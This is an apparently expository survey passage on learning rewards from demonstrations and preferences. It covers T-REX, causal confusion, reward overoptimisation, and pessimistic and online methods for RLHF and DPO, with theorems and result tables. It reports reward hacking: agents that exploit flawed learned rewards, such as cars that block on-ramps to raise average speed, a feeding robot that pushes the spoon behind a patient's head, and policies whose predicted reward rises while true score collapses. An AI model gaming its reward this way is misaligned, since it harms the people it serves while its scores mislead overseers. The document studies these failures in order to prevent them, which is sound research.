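The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best policy in true reward. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the trained policy's feature counts differ from the best policy's, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the learned reward's largest error in any state, and $\gamma$ is the discount per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in a single state raises the required shortfall by 2. A poor demonstrator is easier to beat, but the condition requires the learned reward to be accurate in every state, including states that no demonstrator reached. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so T-REX and D-REX can succeed without meeting it.

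Brown and colleagues show that rankings can quickly shrink the set of possible rewards. If each comparison ruled out a random half of the remaining rewards, seven comparisons would eliminate 99% of them. But comparisons between noisier and less noisy copies of one demonstrator are far from random, and many rule out the same rewards.

### Features that only correlate with success

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that reward misidentification can persist even with a very large number of such comparisons. They made trajectories by adding noise to an expert policy, as D-REX does with its copied policy, and labelled 52,326 pairs by the true reward. They then trained one agent on the reward learned from these pairs and another on the true reward.

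| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with a robot arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing agent above the successful one, so poor training of the agent does not explain the failures.

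In the feeding task, for example, almost every trajectory approached the patient's mouth from the front. In that data, the distance between spoon and mouth is nearly interchangeable with the signed difference in their positions. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The network learned the signed difference, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A few labelled trajectories behind the head would have distinguished the two, but a noisy expert rarely produces them.

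In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly more common in high-reward states, and the agent learned to spin its arm. Removing joint velocities and other irrelevant inputs helped a great deal. This didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the network had used it wrongly. Increasing the data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching.

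Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for leaving the reward's training data. This made performance worse, which they attribute to the agent exploiting the penalty as well. HalfCheetah was an exception to the general pattern, as its learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 or more pairs. This is probably because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input. The result fits T-REX's success on the same robot and suggests that extrapolation works best where one simple feature accounts for most of the reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for a reward model's reliance on accidental correlations.

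### Demonstrations as a source of exploration

T-REX and D-REX collect no labels once the agent starts training. An earlier paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), combined demonstrations with comparisons collected during training. An expert game tester first recorded several games, and the agent learned to imitate them. The agent then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of clips from its own play, with up to 6,800 labels over the run. Most labels came from the true game score.

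Demonstrations made a large difference in four of the nine games: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. They made no significant difference in most of the others. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. An untrained agent almost never scores there, so most pairs of clips give no reason to prefer one over the other. With demonstrations, the agent reached places where the clips differed.

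Demonstrations lowered the agent's score in Enduro, a racing game. The agent reached about 1,600 points without them and 1,200 with them, while the expert averaged 641. One term in the training loss required the agent to value the expert's action above every alternative by a fixed margin. Like the maximum-entropy model, this term penalizes whatever the expert didn't do. Gradually removing it improved scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where imitating the expert had supplied the exploration.

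The quality of the demonstrations makes it hard to compare this method with T-REX directly. The table gives scores for the seven games with results for both methods. For the method by Ibarz and colleagues, it uses the version that generated extra labels by preferring demonstration clips to the agent's early play.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for Ibarz and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues |
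|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 19,844 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 79 | 85 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 803 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 99,320 | 35,000 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 0 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 99,450 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 101,120 | 500 |

T-REX beat its demonstrators more often partly because they were weak. In Seaquest, it outscored its best demonstration, which reached less than 1% of the expert's record. But in Montezuma's Revenge, it scored zero when given demonstrations by novice human players, the best of whom scored 2,600.

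Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not work significantly better than learning the reward and the policy together in any game. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model rewarded too highly. As in the HalfCheetah retraining failures, the new agent trained without fresh labels that could have corrected the reward.

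### Several imperfect demonstrators

Recent work asks how much a learner can recover when no demonstrator is close to optimal and nobody has ranked them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, return to the set of all rewards that fit, as Ng and Russell defined it, but relax the requirement. The designer declares a bound $\epsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ may fall short of the best policy, and keeps only the rewards that satisfy every bound:

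$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi \mid r) - J(\pi_k \mid r) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

Unlike maximum-entropy fitting, the new method doesn't let a common mistake outweigh a rare skill. If one demonstrator in five does something well and the other four make the same mistake, maximum-entropy fitting gives the mistake a reward ln 4, or about 1.4 units, higher. The new method rules out any reward under which the skilled demonstrator performs too poorly, because that reward violates the demonstrator's bound, however many others make the mistake.

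Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew the right action at one portal and otherwise walked as if portals did not exist. They defined error as the gap, under the learned reward, between the truly best policy and the policy that scored highest. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy. They left out a T-REX-style method, reporting that it did worse than both and needed rankings that the demonstrators did not have.

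They found a similar difference with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that learned to score chains of arithmetic tool calls. Each of up to five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made wrong calls with the rest. The new method scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average. Maximum entropy did so 32% of the time, worse than guessing, because most of the calls it learned from were wrong.

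Contrary to the older picture, these results do not require any demonstrator to be good, provided that the demonstrators together cover the skills the task requires and the declared bounds are fairly tight. Kim and colleagues prove a version of this. They also prove that maximum-entropy and ranking methods can keep a fixed error on data from which their own method recovers the reward almost exactly. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the bounds like any other training setting, since the bounds are usually unknown in practice.

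*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticizes the assumptions behind T-REX and D-REX, arguing that extra noise may not steadily lower performance in complex tasks and that an agent trained on a fixed reward can reach states absent from the demonstrations. The paper's method infers each demonstrator's skill from the data, without rankings.

Demonstrations still don't determine the reward for behaviour that no demonstrator shows. In the three-path example, suppose rewards are non-negative and sum to one, and the designer declares that the demonstrators fall at most 0.1 short of the best choice. Rewards of 0.48 for left, zero for right and 0.52 for the third path satisfy this bound, so the third path may be the best. But training a policy requires a single reward function, and Kim and colleagues choose the one that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. If the baseline picks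 paths at random, that rule gives left a reward of one and the third path zero.

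## The case for discounting untried behaviour

Suppose a reward model scores response A at 1.00 and response B at 1.05. Thousands of comparisons included A, so its score is probably right to within 0.05. Only two included B, so its score could easily be wrong by a whole unit. Standard training still prefers B because both RLHF and DPO treat the estimated reward as exact, as *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out. A *pessimistic* learner scores each response by the lowest reward consistent with the data, which is about 0.95 for A and around zero for B, so it chooses A.

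Training pushes the policy towards such errors because it favours whatever scores highest. The result is *reward overoptimisation*, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between learned and true reward grows predictably with the amount of optimisation, and in DPO-style methods the decline can begin before the first pass through the data is complete. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case to a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly.

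The same thing happens with hand-written rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let the highway flow freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so ordinary traffic did not show that average speed could rise without shortening commutes.

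### When the judge is wrong too

Fresh labels would correct such errors only if the judge recognises unfamiliar kinds of bad behaviour, and the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it would. They used a gold reward model as the judge but didn't train a policy directly on it, because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. The judge in that experiment was a model, though, and people may make different mistakes.

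Xie and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that recognising a good new idea is usually easier than producing one, just as checking a proof is easier than writing one. That seems right for proofs and programs, but less obviously right for a long, confidently worded answer on a subject the judge doesn't know.

If judges err systematically, statistical pessimism offers little protection. Each mistaken label reduces the estimated uncertainty around the wrong score, so the lowest reward consistent with the data rises along with the estimate. A penalty for departing from the reference policy would still help, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

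### A greedy policy that more data does not rescue

Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem in which following the best estimate of the reward keeps failing. It is a *bandit*, meaning the learner makes a single choice from a fixed list of actions. The reward for each of the four actions is a weighted sum of two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1 (a third weight exists only to satisfy a technical condition).

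The judge compares action 1 with action 2 in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, and action 2 with action 3 in the remaining one. The judge never compares action 4, which is the best. Actions 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so their comparisons estimate the second weight well. The estimate of the first weight depends entirely on the single comparison of actions 2 and 3. Action 3 is better than action 2 by one unit, but a Bradley-Terry judge prefers action 2 about 27% of the time.

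After such an upset, the maximum-likelihood fit sets the first weight to the largest value the designer's limit allows. The table shows the result with 10,000 comparisons of actions 1 and 2.

| Action | Features | True reward | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Lowest reward consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
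| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

For action 4, the last column shows the value two standard errors below the estimate. For actions 1 and 2, it shows the value at the lower limit on the weights, because even the lowest permitted first weight would produce the upset nearly one time in five.

A greedy policy picks action 1 and loses one unit. More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 don't change this, so the average loss stays near 0.27 however large $n$ is. The theorem states a looser bound of 0.1. A pessimistic policy picks action 4. Although no judge has seen action 4, its one feature is what distinguishes action 1 from action 2, so the data cover it well. With fewer than about 1,600 comparisons, the lowest reward for action 4 consistent with the data would be below zero, and the pessimistic policy would pick action 3 instead and lose 0.1.

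The example depends on one pair still having only one label while the other gets thousands. A fixed data-collecting policy would eventually compare both pairs many times, and the greedy policy would then choose correctly. But a dataset of language-model responses of any size is likely to include many kinds of response that appear only once.

### Pessimistic estimation step by step

The general procedure begins with the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$. The learner then builds a *confidence set*, which contains all the weights that remain plausible given the data:

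$$\Theta = \Big\{\theta : \|\theta - \hat\theta\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le f\Big\}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top$$

Here $x_i$ is the difference between the features of the two actions in pair $i$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The matrix $\Sigma$ records which feature differences the judges saw. The set is narrow in directions where they saw many differences and wide in the others. Its radius $f$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the designer chooses it so that the set contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$.

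Next, the learner computes each policy's value under the least favourable weights in the set. If $\phi_\pi$ denotes the average features of the actions that policy $\pi$ takes, this worst-case value has an exact formula:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top(\phi_\pi - v) - f\cdot\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi - v)\big\|$$

The first term is the ordinary estimate, and the second is a deduction for poor coverage. The vector $v$ is a baseline, which is useful because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data. The learner then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value.

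With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ in plain expected reward $V$ by at most

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\phi_{\pi^*} - v)\big\|$$

where $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of features, $B$ is the limit on the size of the weights, and $\gamma$ becomes very small when large reward gaps are possible. The last factor is the coverage term. It measures how well the compared pairs reveal the reward of the best policy's actions. In the four-action bandit it is about 1. If the best action had depended on the first feature, which only one comparison tested, the term would have been about $\sqrt{n}$ and the bound would never shrink.

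Only the best policy's coverage appears in the bound, and the proof shows why. It splits the shortfall into three parts:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

(with the baseline subtracted throughout). The middle part cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case value. If the true weights are in the set, the last part cannot be positive either, because a worst-case value then never exceeds the true one. That leaves the first part, the learner's uncertainty about the best policy. A greedy learner has no such limit on the last part, which can be large when the learner picks an overrated action. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

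A neural network's reward is not a weighted sum of fixed features, so developers cannot run the procedure directly on a language model. Some use a reward ensemble as a rough confidence set. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine the members' scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The second and third are pessimistic, but they still miss errors that all members share. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to systems that sample several responses and return the one with the highest score. Before the system chooses, the method subtracts a penalty from each score, which is small for responses typical of the model and large for unusual ones.

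### The KL penalty as rough pessimism

The KL penalty is a substitute that takes much less computation, and developers were using it before this theory existed. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a rationale for it. In effect, the penalty subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from a response's score, so a response that the reference policy rarely gives needs a higher reward to become common.

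The KL penalty matches pessimism only loosely. The deduction depends on how often the reference policy gives a response, not on how many labels the response has, so even ten thousand labels in its favour wouldn't reduce the deduction. The deduction also grows slowly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, a common setting for DPO, the best policy under the penalty may give some responses up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as often as the reference policy does.

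DPO gets even less protection from the penalty than RLHF does, as Song and colleagues show with an example of three responses. The reference policy gives only the first two. Suppose DPO's implied reward is too low by 0.01 units for both of them. The errors are equal, so the implied reward still predicts every preference perfectly. At β = 0.05, however, the errors lower the probability of each of these two responses by 18%. Probabilities must add up to one, so the missing 18% goes to the third response, for which there are no data. The KL divergence is then infinite, but this doesn't affect DPO's loss, which is calculated only from responses in the dataset.

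Training with online samples avoids this particular failure, because the penalty then applies to whatever the current policy produces, including the third response. If the learned reward stays between $-R$ and $R$, the divergence of the trained policy cannot exceed $2R/\beta$. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs all-policy coverage, which they call *global*, while online training needs only *local coverage* of policies within that divergence. Each method's shortfall in the regularised objective $J$ is then at most proportional to

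$$C \times \sqrt{\text{mean squared reward error on the reference policy's responses}}$$

with $C$ as the largest probability ratio among the policies that require coverage.

A "local" limit can still admit policies very far from the reference policy. With $R = 1$ and β = 0.05, the limit on the divergence is 40, which admits a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of $e^{-40}$. The ratio $C$ could then exceed $10^{17}$. Song and colleagues themselves conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak to provide the guarantee of full pessimism, which requires covering only the best policy.

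They also tested HyPO, a modest fix that adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%, and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. The lower divergence fits the theory, though HyPO's win rates were still below those published for PPO.

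### A penalty that tracks the reward model's error

Huang and colleagues looked for a penalty that grows as fast as the error it guards against. Let $e$ be the reward model's error on a response. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the average size of the error on a policy's own responses satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \le \sqrt{\bar C(\pi)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}, \qquad \bar C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

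$\bar C(\pi)$ is the average probability ratio, and subtracting one from it gives the *chi-squared divergence* (some papers then halve it). For a policy that always gives one response, the error can grow tenfold and the KL divergence is 4.6 if the reference policy gives that response 1% of the time. If the reference policy gives it one time in a million, the error can grow a thousandfold, but the KL divergence is only 13.8.

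Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turn this into a small change to DPO called χPO. Wherever DPO uses $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, χPO uses $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} + \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and it limits the size of the result. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the probability ratio can reach roughly 21 under χPO, compared with 485 million under DPO. For a suitable β, the shortfall from any comparison policy $\pi^*$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\bar C(\pi^*)/n}$, so only the policy one hopes to match needs good coverage. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee if judges may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

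One of their examples shows what the stronger penalty gains and gives up. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1 in 2,000. One rare response is worth 1 and the other is worth nothing, as are all the remaining responses. The learner knows all of this except which rare response is worth 1. A dataset of 1,000 pairs has about a 14% chance of containing neither rare response, in which case the learner can only guess. The table gives the average true reward of the best policy under each penalty at β = 0.05.

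| Learner's guess | KL penalty alone | With the chi-squared penalty added |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.98 | 0.50 |

After a wrong guess, the policy with the KL penalty alone gives the worthless response 96% of the time, while the pessimistic policy gives the safe response more than 99% of the time. If right and wrong guesses are equally likely, both policies average 0.50. Pessimism removes the risk here without improving the average, and the theorems about it concern the worst case.

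The experiments compared χPO with DPO on summarisation, with three runs per setting. DPO is usually trained for one pass through the data at β = 0.05.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it still works at settings where DPO fails. This helps a developer who can't measure true quality during training and so can't tell when to stop, but χPO's best policy was no better than DPO's.

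### Penalties on visited states

In tasks with many steps, small changes in a policy's actions can lead to very different situations. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy controls insulin for a simulated patient with diabetes, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, the two policies' actions look similar, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures, here counted over pairs of states and actions.

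Their theorem assumes that the imperfect reward $\tilde R$ and the true reward have a correlation of $\rho$ on the reference policy's behaviour. If $\Delta V$ and $\Delta\tilde V$ are a new policy's gains over the reference policy in true and imperfect reward, each in standard deviations, then

$$\Delta V \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta\tilde V - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, the imperfect reward must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action probabilities can give no such guarantee in general.

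The next table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better throughout.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
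| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language-model chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the reference policy. Penalising states made the largest difference for insulin, where the ordinary KL penalty gave no improvement. In the chat task, a response counts as a single action, so there are no later states to penalise. The small gain in that task comes from the chi-squared divergence alone and is within the spread between runs. A designer would need to know the true reward to choose the best penalty weight, though the new penalty worked over a wider range of weights. The flawed reward was hand-written in every task except chat, so these results support staying near familiar behaviour in general more than they support any explanation of how learned rewards fail.

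### What pessimism gives up

All these guarantees are relative to what the data cover. If the best response is one that the reference policy almost never gives, a pessimistic learner is designed to neglect it, and doing so still satisfies the theorems. In their example, Huang and colleagues call it hopeless to compete with the best rare response, and they compare the learned policy with the safe one instead.

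Defenders of pessimism argue that no algorithm can extract information that the data don't contain. A pessimistic learner can still be guaranteed to do about as well as any policy the data cover well, and never much worse than the reference policy. Dropping pessimism also doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the neglected response. The failure that Xie and colleagues proved for passive exploration also affects offline DPO, and either method may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with $1/\beta$ to find the better action.

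We can test this directly in the two-action example, where the reference policy gives B only 1% of the time. A greedy learner chooses B whenever B wins most of the A–B comparisons. A pessimistic learner chooses B only if B wins so often that the result would occur less than 2.5% of the time if the two responses were equally good. The table shows how often each learner chooses B when B is truly one unit better and when it is one unit worse.

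| A–B labels | B better: greedy | B better: pessimist | B worse: greedy | B worse: pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| 5 | 88% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 20 | 98% | 54% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

Twenty A–B labels take about 1,000 pairs to collect, and even then the pessimist misses the better response almost half the time. With one label, pessimism has the lower expected loss only if the prior chance that B is better is below 27%. That threshold falls to about 12% with five labels and about 2% with twenty. In this example, the objection holds unless there is good reason to expect B to be bad.

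With language models, there is often reason to expect untried behaviour to be worse, because most strings of text that a competent model never writes are worse than what it does write. A policy trained on a flawed reward has an enormous number of these strings to choose from. Suppose that instead of one B there are 1,000 rare responses, each with a single label against A, and only one of them is better than A. About 270 of the bad ones will win their comparison by luck. A greedy learner that picks among the winners will almost certainly adopt a bad response, while a pessimistic learner will stay with A. The disagreement is largely about which of these two situations a given task resembles.

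Penalties that ignore the labels forgo more reward. Suppose it is certain that B is one unit better. At β = 0.1, adding the chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty cuts B's share under the best policy from 99.6% to 9%, and β has to fall to 0.01 before B reaches 93%. In Huang and colleagues' theory, however, β should shrink as the dataset grows, so any response with nonzero reference probability can eventually become likely under the best policy.

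Neither learner in the table could request more labels. For a learner that could, pessimism would be a poor way to choose what to label next, because a policy that avoids B produces few new comparisons that include B. Zhu and colleagues, whose theorem supports pessimism when the data is fixed, suggest that a learner that can collect more data should compare the pairs that the existing data covers worst. Other researchers drop pessimism once new labels are available and follow the current best estimate.

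## The case for relying on fresh samples from the current policy

Suppose the learner in the two-action example, where the reference policy seldom gives B, can keep requesting labels. The first 1,000 pairs contain about 20 comparisons of A with B, which together will almost certainly favour B. If the estimated reward gap is about right and β is 0.1, the retrained policy gives B more than 99% of the time. Each new pair then compares a response from this policy with one from the reference policy. Nearly all of the next 1,000 pairs therefore compare A with B, and the standard error of the estimated gap falls from about 0.5 to 0.07.

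Some researchers conclude on theoretical grounds that a learner that can collect new labels needs neither pessimism nor a novelty bonus. As the policy improves, its samples shift the data towards the behaviour whose reward matters most. The learner can therefore stay greedy and explore passively, by collecting labels on what its current policy produces and refitting the reward model.

### How fresh comparisons improve coverage

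Xiong and colleagues gave an early version of the argument. They consider a learner that starts with an existing dataset covering the best policy reasonably well. For each new pair, the learner draws one response from a greedy main policy and the other from the reference policy. The bound on how far the main policy falls short of the best policy depends on how well the old and new comparisons together reveal the difference in reward between the best policy and the reference policy. Each new pair compares the main policy with the reference policy, so it measures approximately that difference, and the approximation gets better as the main policy improves.

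This gain is expected but not proven. In their final bound, Xiong and colleagues conservatively ignore any coverage from the new data. They also assume that the old dataset is about as large as the new one, which they consider realistic because Llama 2's developers started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected 1.4 million more.

### Greedy sampling step by step

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* does without the initial dataset. The current policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, and each round has four steps:

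1. Draw a prompt, then one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask the judge which response is better.
3. Refit the reward model by maximum likelihood to all the labels so far.
4. Replace the current policy with the exact optimum of the regularised objective $J$ for that reward model.

An optimistic algorithm would add a bonus for uncertain responses before step 4. The greedy algorithm uses the estimate as it is.

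The proof relies on a lemma about the policies that step 4 can produce. Write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$ and suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\eta r}/Z$. The numerator lies between 1 and $e^{\eta}$, and so does $Z$, because it is an average of such numerators. Therefore

$$e^{-\eta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; e^{\eta}$$

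The KL penalty keeps the policy from dropping any response completely, however low its estimated reward. Responses with mistakenly low scores therefore keep turning up, and new labels can correct those scores. In an ordinary bandit problem, by contrast, a greedy learner always picks the action with the highest estimate and may never try another.

The next table applies this to the two-action example. It shows how often a pair compares A with B.

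| Penalty weight β | Current reward estimate | One response from the reference policy | Both responses from the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B one unit above A (the truth) | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| 1 | B one unit below A | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | B one unit above A (the truth) | 98.6% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | B one unit below A | 1.0% | 0.00009% |

At β = 1, the current policy's randomness still supplies a useful share of the exploration after a mistake. At β = 0.1, the reference policy supplies almost all of it, and a learner that drew both responses from the mistaken policy would compare A with B about once in 1.1 million pairs. Drawing one response from the reference policy is therefore an important part of the algorithm, but many practical online methods leave it out.

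### Why the regret grows slowly

The paper measures success by regret, the total shortfall of the current policies over $T$ rounds:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big]$$

The reference policy's responses don't count towards this total. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of order

$$e^{\eta}\; d\; \log(N T/\delta)$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. The *eluder dimension* $d$ measures how often a new pair can surprise a learner that has already fitted all the earlier ones. If reward is a weighted sum of features, $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The formula shows only the main dependence on $\eta$, and the full proof gives a factor of $4\eta e^{2\eta+1}$.

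The logarithm comes from the shape of the regularised objective. For an estimated reward $\hat r$ and a true reward $r^*$, the shortfall in one round satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \;\le\; \eta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]$$

where $\pi'$ is the optimal policy for some blend of the two rewards. A small error in the reward moves the policy only slightly away from the maximum of $J$, where the objective is flat, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. The average squared error after $t$ labels shrinks like $1/t$, and adding up $1/t$ over $T$ rounds gives about $\log T$. Without the penalty, a small error can switch the policy from one action to another. The loss then shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the total grows like $\sqrt{T}$. After a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $\log T$ is about 14.

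The argument requires the lemma because the labels control the error on responses from the policies that supplied the data, while the inequality involves the error on responses from $\pi'$. All these policies are within a factor $e^{\eta}$ of the reference policy and therefore within $e^{2\eta}$ of each other, so the squared error can grow by at most $e^{2\eta}$.

The paper proves a similar bound for judges with circular preferences. No reward function can represent such preferences, so the target becomes the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to be preferred. The proof contains terms as large as $e^{9\eta}$.

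The simulations are small, with six actions, prompts that are random lists of five numbers, and $\eta$ = 1. Over five repetitions, the greedy algorithm's regret grew much like that of optimistic algorithms with two sizes of bonus, but was slightly higher. The greedy algorithm also converged at $\eta$ = 2 and 3. The simulated conditions are easy for the greedy algorithm, because at $\eta$ = 1 the policy can change an action's probability by a factor of at most 2.7. The simulations don't test cases where the best response is rare and the penalty is weak.

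### What fresh samples add

The regret bound shows that greedy learning can succeed, but not that fresh samples are better than old ones. The same paper proves that a greedy learner with a fixed dataset also needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\epsilon$ to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. The bound for this learner contains the same factor $e^{2\eta}$ and requires the dataset to cover the reference policy's responses, as data from the reference policy would. The fast rate therefore comes from the KL penalty, and the case for collecting new data has to rest on other results.

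One such result is by Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, who were the first to prove the $1/\epsilon$ rate. They also proved that no method can improve on its order when $\epsilon$ is small. Their algorithm has two stages. It fits a reward to labelled responses from the reference policy, then collects more labels using the policy that is optimal for that reward. With rewards on a fixed scale, the number of labels it needs is of order

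$$\max\!\big(\eta^2 D^2,\; \eta/\epsilon\big)\,\log N$$

where $D$ measures how poorly the reference policy covers other behaviour. Once $\epsilon$ is smaller than $1/(\eta D^2)$, the second term is the larger one and $D$ no longer matters. Poor coverage imposes a one-off cost at the start instead of making every later improvement more expensive.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compare fresh and fixed data directly. In each round of their algorithm, the current policy supplies both responses in every pair, a judge labels a batch of $n$ pairs, and DPO trains a new policy on that batch. Reward is a weighted sum of features. Let $r_k$ be an upper limit on the distance between the learned and correct weights after round $k$, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the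 target. Apart from logarithmic factors, each round then gives

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\propto\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

If the first batch is large enough to bring the policy closer to the target, coverage improves, so a second batch of the same size is more informative than the first. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per round until the batch size limits further progress.

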